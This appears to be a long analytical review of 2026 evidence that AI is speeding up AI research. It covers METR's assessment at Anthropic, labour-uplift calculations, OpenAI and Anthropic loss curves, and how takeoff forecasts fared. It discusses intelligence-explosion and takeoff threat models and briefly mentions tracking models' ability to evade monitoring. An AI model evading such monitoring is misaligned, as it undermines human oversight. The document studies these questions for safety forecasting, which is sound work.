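A change in the mix of companies can produce much of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts at 10 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. Any chart that tracks the industry's best model could steepen in a similar way when a faster-improving company takes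 the lead.

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026) tests for an acceleration in the work AI is supposed to produce by comparing rates of public discovery before and after January 2026, whether or not AI got the credit. The clearest change was in the discovery of security flaws. OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic, and curl transfers data between computers.

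| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Some of the extra flaws are minor. Of the 15 curl flaws with signs of AI involvement, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In one database, reported flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but flaws that attackers had exploited rose only 10%. The second figure may still grow, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Companies have also spent heavily on finding flaws, so the totals reflect spending as well as AI ability.

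Cunningham and Rush found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI contributed to three solutions in 2026 on five well-known lists of open problems, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In November, after that count, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists. Solutions to the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also appeared to come faster, but their dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain.

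Algorithmic progress did not clearly accelerate. METR followed seven series, including the chess program Stockfish, the best bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices, and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Stockfish kept gaining around 50 Elo points a year, and the only change whose contributor credited a language model made the program 0.6% faster. Five AI contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress in the training contest. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a cheap method using AI improved on the best known result in every optimisation problem they tried.

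The difference plausibly arises because old software contains many flaws nobody has looked for, while each record in a popular contest has survived years of attempts to beat it. METR also suggests that AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, and that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. Ease of checking does not explain the difference, because a computer can check a faster algorithm about as easily as a security flaw.

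The last possibility limits what the study can show about an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms are the part of this record that would feed back into AI progress, and AI companies have the strongest reasons to hide them. Anthropic has also restricted how much a public version of Claude helps with building frontier models. Public algorithms could therefore improve at the old rate while the companies' private ones improve much faster.

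### How long a new slope takes to show

If a seven-month doubling time suddenly fell to 3.6 months, the true horizon would be 1.8 times the old trend's forecast after six months, 3 times after a year and 9 times after two years. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. With errors of that size, a single model's measured horizon would not be clearly above the old trend until about nine months after the change.

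Several models together can reveal the change sooner, but recognizing it still took a long time. METR suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up, and in January 2026 it estimated a much shorter doubling time. Epoch AI published its test in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview and about two years after the break, which is dated to early 2024. Anyone who waited for that confirmation before abandoning the seven-month trend would have used an outdated trend for almost two years.

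A forecaster can reduce this error by publishing forecasts from several starting years and treating the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. In January 2026, METR's three fits put a one-month horizon between 14 and 32 months away. But that range assumes that one of the past slopes will continue. METR later reported a further acceleration at Anthropic that began in about October 2025, three months before METR published the revised trend and six months before Epoch AI's test. A second change of slope may therefore have begun before forecasters had agreed on the first.

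## The speed-up measured at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

METR found the second change of slope in data from inside Anthropic. A small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, was at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team studied staff surveys and figures on hiring, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

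### Twice the earlier pace

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

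The main public evidence for the speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

This figure depends heavily on how METR analysed the scores. Other choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

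METR's confidence therefore rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. But much of that material could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, so outsiders might remain unsure even if they saw all of it.

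METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier pace. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Consistent with this, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, later said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far less. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Davidson cautions that METR was not confident of this, and that Anthropic redacted its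 analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures in the months before. Its August Risk Report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements in its models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

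Mowshowitz compares METR's figure with two estimates from system cards, the documents in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks.

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private Risk Report, August 2026 | Just below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about late September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's AECI estimate, November 2026 | 1.9 |

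The August report compares the speed of research with AI to its speed without AI, while METR compares the past year's progress with progress in earlier years. If METR's 80% guess is right, the pace of progress has doubled even though AI is making research less than twice as fast, so METR's estimate and Anthropic's public statement in August could both be correct.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic wrote it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments on managing risk as models become more capable. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted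 parts, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so nobody can say in which month Anthropic's progress reached twice its earlier pace. A company that commits to act at a factor of two also has to commit to a method for calculating it.

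### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of this speed-up in three steps.

The first step separates software from hardware. Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose training compute supplied a share c of earlier growth and software supplied the other 1 − c. If total growth doubles while training compute grows as before, software has to supply 2 − c, so it must improve faster by a factor of

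(2 − c)/(1 − c).

This figure is 2.5 if training compute supplied a third of earlier growth and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step calculates how much more labour would produce the speed-up in software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, the speed of research then rises with the square root of labour, provided computing power for experiments stays on its old trend. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

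The labour uplift needed for a given software speed-up depends heavily on the second assumption. The table shows the uplift needed for each speed-up under Cotra's assumption and under three others from the earlier discussion of computing bottlenecks.

| How labour and computing power combine | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labour has 55% of the weight | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
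| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Cobb–Douglas, labour has a third of the weight | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights, harder to substitute (ρ = −0.4) | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |

The estimated uplift also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI accounts for all of the doubling, equal weights give an uplift of 6.3 to 9. If AI accounts for 80% and the other factors also worked through software, the uplift is 3.7 to 4.6.

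In the third step, Cotra allows for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help increasingly to sustain the new pace. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, and AI then doubled that pace for six months. Software would be √3 ≈ 1.73 times as efficient as on the old trend. If r is 1, each further percentage gain would take 1.73 times as much research as on that trend. Keeping up the doubled pace would therefore require 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times the research effort, which with equal weights takes 3.46² ≈ 12 times the labour. If software progress had become 2.5 times as fast instead of 2, it would take over 30 times the labour.

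Cotra herself guesses that the uplift is about 10 today, though she thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower. She compares this to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She also notes that staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from Anthropic's internal models.

Anthropic staff had earlier reported much smaller speed-ups, and even those reports met with doubt. In July, METR (2026) cited estimates of about 4x from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and about 2x from a METR study, and noted that both came with strong cautions. Only 4 of the 18 people in the Mythos survey thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift above 2x from how much code Anthropic staff merged per day, which was 8 times its 2021–2024 level. This inference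 assumes the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI being worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. It calls an uplift that large very unlikely. People who say that AI makes them 12 times as productive may only mean that they finish certain tasks 12 times as fast. Their answers agree with Cotra's calculation but do little to confirm it, since her figure could easily have come out at 4 or 30.

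Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The acceleration will compound only if each gain in capability adds enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further gains. A single doubling of pace is consistent with compounding, but also with progress that continues at the faster pace for a while and then slows.

### A steeper fall in OpenAI's loss

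Two and a half weeks after METR's assessment, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since GPT-3.5, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

At the first rate, OpenAI would need seven years to make the progress it would make in one year at the second. If computing power grows at a constant percentage rate, a scaling law predicts that progress will slow, because each further increase brings a smaller fall in loss. OpenAI must therefore have scaled up much faster, found better methods or started using improvements it could not use before.

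Techkoll reports that two measures of capability, the ECI and the MCI, did not break from their trends when OpenAI's loss did. So a fall in loss seven times as steep does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra or a related internal model. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had enough time to fix its problems, apply its accumulated research and scale up. On this view, ordinary human research would look like a sudden acceleration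 because the results of so much of it appeared on the chart within a few months.

OpenAI's figures give this explanation some support. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. So part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. The table compares GPT-4.5 with the first and newest models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out the models between those two.

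| Period | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (late 2022) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.99 to 0.876 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.5 to the internal model of November 2026 | 0.876 to 0.732 | 0.08 |

Measured this way, progress in the second period was only about 1.6 times as fast as in the first. This probably understates the change, because part of GPT-4.5's low loss came from its unusually large size. Also, almost all the progress in the second period came in 2026. But the comparison shows that much of the factor of seven comes from the weak models of 2025.

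gw called this the explanation to beat and thought METR should have included it. It is a good explanation of when the break came. It explains less well why OpenAI solved its pretraining problems in early 2026, when AI was already doing much of the company's coding, and gw did not claim to know that it was right.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1, which came out in 2023. The curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model shows a large drop in loss and has a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

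The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, partly because they come from different code. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic also divides text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes need some care, because spreading the same improvement over more tokens makes a slope shallower. The ratio of a company's new slope to its old one avoids this problem, because the number of tokens affects both slopes equally.

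If Anthropic's loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, OpenAI's two lost years could not fully explain the speed-up. Possible common causes include AI assistance, better chips, and ideas that spread between the companies. A large drop in November does not show that the trend broke in February, because the drop could be the first result of a larger training run, much like the recovery gw sees at OpenAI.

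### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has also published estimates of how much research its AI agents can do. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers how researchers use the agents and what they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
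|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's time-horizon formula to the middle of each range gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which means it doubled about every five months. In METR's November update, the doubling time was 3.6 months and the best models had horizons of about a week. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and it may understate the improvement because researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as agents get better.

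Agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If AI takes over a share f of a researcher's work and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher works 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is about 1.9 times as fast if the share is 46% and about 4.8 times if it is 79%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 90% of the work.

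These figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift at OpenAI, although they don't rule one out. Agents can save time on tasks they don't finish alone, and they can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But checking an agent's work takes time that the formula leaves out, which reduces the uplift. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI in automation.

In September, in an earlier post under the same title, OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It said overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research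 priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Reinforcement learning at two companies

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist comments on METR's assessment and doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration. The best ECI score across the industry began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and RL. Nostalgebraist attributes this change to an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate in 2024, but their rate of increase also roughly doubled in late 2025.

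Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents were not good enough in 2024. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up, a year later, could not also be a one-time gain from large-scale RL.

The comparison with OpenAI weakens the case that a doubled rate of progress must come from AI assistance. OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear after it sped up, so a change in training can apparently sustain twice the old pace for a long time. Such a change may also have started Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit METR's view that factors other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025.

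However, Anthropic was already training models with RL before its break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored at least 7 points higher on AECI than Claude 3.6 Sonnet with the same pretraining loss. RL therefore explains the break only if its amount or quality increased greatly around October 2025. METR saw data on RL that Anthropic has not released. RL also cannot explain a lower pretraining loss, because companies measure that loss before RL begins. Someone who rejects AI assistance as the explanation at both companies needs RL to explain Anthropic's capability scores and something else, such as gw's account, to explain OpenAI's loss.

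### Computing power for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after accounting for the computing power used for research. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can keep the compute for its final training runs on its earlier trend while giving researchers many more chips for experiments.

Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before, and computing power for experiments has grown to 2.5 times what the old trend would have given. With Cotra's equal weights, the extra chips alone speed up research by √2.5, or 1.58 times. The remaining factor of 1.58 has to come from labour, which requires an uplift of 2.5 instead of the 6.3 needed without the extra chips. AI then gets half the credit, even if no other input has changed, and any further increase in computing power for experiments would take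 its share below half.

This objection to Cotra's figure is serious because it changes the answer by a large factor even if progress has doubled. If Anthropic hired researchers faster than before, that would also change the answer, because part of the extra labour would be human. METR looked at Anthropic's staffing data, but the published estimates omit the figures an outsider would need to repeat the calculation.

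### One jump at Mythos

Other readers see a single jump that came when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a line of models larger than its earlier Opus line. A company that trains a much larger model than before can get a one-time gain and then return to its old rate of improvement. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research but did not share the details.

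Mowshowitz thought a jump alone was a reasonable explanation when only data on public models was available. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, whose scores continue to rise faster than the old trend, which counts against that explanation. But not all of these results are independent. Two have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

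A jump and a steeper slope differ mainly in how fast scores rise afterwards. Suppose Anthropic's score rose 29 points in a year. If the slope stayed at its old 15 points a year and a jump came halfway through, the jump would have to be 14 points, and models would gain only 7.5 points in the six months after it. If there was no jump and the slope was 29 points a year, they would gain 14.5 points in those six months. dprkay's preferred combination, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, would give about 12.

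Under the combination, human researchers could have produced the jump, and Anthropic's internal use of Mythos could then have sped up the work that followed. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available inside the company and its effect on later models, so the first few models after Mythos may be weak evidence of how much it helped.

### Data that could separate the explanations

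| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Progress keeps speeding up as models improve | Output of researchers who use the newest models, compared with others who use older ones |
| RL arriving late at Anthropic | Anthropic's slope stays at about twice the old one | Computing power spent on RL each month, and the dates when other companies scaled it up |
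| More computing power for experiments | Progress follows the number of chips available to researchers | Monthly experiment compute and research staff |
| OpenAI catching up | OpenAI's loss goes back to falling more slowly | Training compute for each model, and its loss |
| A jump at Mythos | Later models gain about 15 AECI points a year | AECI scores for each model size, including unreleased models |

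In the first and most direct test, Anthropic or OpenAI would randomly assign some research teams to work for two months with a year-old model, then compare how much those teams and the others improved a fixed training process. This would measure the uplift without relying on staff estimates. It would slow the company's progress somewhat, and it would miss any benefit that one team's use of the new model brought to another.

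A company could also train a small model every month with its latest methods and the same amount of computing power. If the loss of these small models had fallen steadily through 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 would seem to have come from applying a backlog of earlier research to its large models. If their loss had started to fall faster in 2026, research would have sped up. AI companies routinely train small models to plan larger ones, so OpenAI may already have most of the data.

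Some useful figures may become public. Kaplan said that Anthropic wants to share data with OpenAI and other companies. According to oaoage, it plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

It would take longer to tell from public scores alone whether the doubled pace is holding steady or still rising. If Anthropic continued at 29 points a year, it would gain 14.5 points in the next six months. If its pace rose steadily to twice that over a year, it would gain about 18. That 3.6-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI, for example, gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. After a full year the gap would be 14.5 points, which would be easy to detect.

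## Forecasts made in advance and how they came out

Most explanations of the 2026 speed-up came after it had begun, so their supporters could fit them to the data. A forecast with a date and a number is a stricter test, but the two sides of the takeoff debate have made few on which they disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast the near future by extending straight lines, so their views differ mainly about the final period. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

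Christiano suspected that they disagreed about more than this, and offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. He said that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not later cite those years as support for his view. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky guessed that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars were allowed to drive freely on the roads. They did not bet on either guess.

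In the discussion under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed predictions he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own. Ordinary programmers would earn $10 million a year, somebody would spend $10 trillion training one model, and the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he expected a $10 trillion model only after people had dealt with the main danger from AI, so only the prediction about economic growth remained.

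### Growth of 10% in a year

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both accepted that world economic growth of 10% in a year, clearly caused by AI, would be an early sign that Christiano was right. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude recovery from a pandemic, because 10% growth after a year of no growth averages less than 5% a year.

Christiano later drafted a bet on a longer boom. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance that growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045, with automation as the evident cause. Growth of 10% a year compounds to 46% over four years, so this condition is easier to meet than the doubling in four years that he had predicted in 2018.

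He could not find fair terms for the bet. Christiano would win as soon as the four years were over, but Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only when four more years of growth no longer looked possible. Christiano's example of such a moment was a year of 50% growth right after a year below 10%. Yudkowsky expects that moment to come just before the end of the world, when winning a bet is worth very little.

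World growth has not reached 10% in any year since. This is weak evidence about either view, because Christiano never expected such growth by 2026. If AI transformed the world without a year of 10% growth first, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Christiano forecast that revenue from OpenAI's coding tool Codex would double every year. At that rate, even $10 million a year at the end of 2021 would have grown to only $160 million by the end of 2025. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to an announcement quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

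Claude Code is a different product from a different company, so it did not strictly refute Christiano's forecast. But its tenfold growth in three months fits badly with his picture of a product that becomes valuable at a steady rate. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for having said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as Codex. The credit is small because his view also allowed for stagnation.

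### The Olympiad bet

Both sides gave numerical forecasts for only one of their disagreements, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold. An early gold medal for an AI would support Yudkowsky's view.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" to AI being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought this was totally out of reach by then. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he gave 8% to an AI winning gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before the contest and worked within the time limits. He gave perhaps 20% to bronze or silver. His deadline was slightly earlier than Yudkowsky's, and he later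 said he would have given about 10% if the AI had until December 2025 to attempt that year's problems.

In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had thought a specialised theorem prover might manage geometry, certain equations and the easiest problems, which would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which each require a contestant to improvise an idea.

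The 2024 contest went much as he had imagined. Two specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days.

A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, under the contestants' rules and without tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the same score for a Google model. That model wrote its answers in ordinary language within the time limit, and contest officials graded them. The prediction market on the bet was at 45% shortly before the contest, rose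 to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and then resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement.

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and none did. He counted number 6 as the hardest, but used number 3 instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved number 6, but that was an algebra problem and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025 number 6 counted, and Willison notes that OpenAI's and Google's models both solved problems 1 to 5 but not number 6.

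In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest told Christiano that his probabilities for an AI winning gold and for one solving the hardest problem were too close together. The commenter argued that gold should be much more likely, because a computer can work mechanically through several kinds of Olympiad problem that take a person hours. The results fit this argument well.

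### What a factor of two is worth

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule the medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. An observer who thought both views equally likely beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's 67% and Christiano's 33%. An observer who thought Christiano four times as likely to be right should still think him twice as likely. Christiano had given 92% to there being no gold medal and Yudkowsky 84%, so that outcome would have shifted the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1.

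That calculation assumes the two numbers followed from the two theories, but they hardly did. Christiano had thought about the question for a few hours and Yudkowsky for less. When a commenter objected that a doubling was far too much, Christiano moved it to a footnote and agreed that a reader could reasonably update almost not at all.

Christiano also wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change is large, but it is consistent with his 8% probability of a gold medal. Failure should lower his probability of a fast takeoff to about 28%, because 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28.3 ≈ 30.

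He gave reasons to doubt that the result would be much evidence about takeoff. Few people had worked on AI for proving theorems, so the result could not test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. The work had little economic value, and there was almost no earlier trend to extend. AI reached the silver medal level a year before it reached gold, so Yudkowsky was right about the date, but there was no clear evidence of a jump.

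Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave the eventual result much lower probabilities than other people did. One commenter on the 2022 post gave 30%, and another bet the new prediction market down from 58% to 40%. At 40%, the market's probability was five times Christiano's and two and a half times Yudkowsky's. On this record alone, the market was the better forecaster, even though its forecast wasn't based on a theory of takeoff.

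### AI 2027 falls behind its own schedule

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made far more predictions than the two debaters had. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
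|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems. The best score was 72% when the forecast appeared, and models then made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The time horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as the project's forecasting model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

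The project concluded that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but this figure depends on how the grades are averaged. The project preferred to average by category. Giving all 15 predictions equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

The scenario's takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

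Other forecasters also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey whose respondents followed AI closely. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, forecasting only about half of what the companies earned.

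Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* overestimated AI revenue. The series sketched about $100 billion a year, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives a most generous estimate of about $60 billion in March 2026. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was still unresolved when the scorecard appeared.

### The speed-up that most forecasters missed

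*AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that speedup would have come in late 2027. But on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimates were right, AI's effect at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. They called this much acceleration very unexpected.

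By then, the AI Futures Project had spent a year revising its views on this point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model. Much of that delay came from expecting smaller speed-ups before full automation. The older model, which its builders had come to think was too aggressive, was closer to what METR reported eleven months later.

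The project's dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, then gave a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, the whole team expected that to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

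Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had published some of the most detailed forecasts outside the companies. In 2025 he thought AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 mainly if some breakthrough broke the trend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

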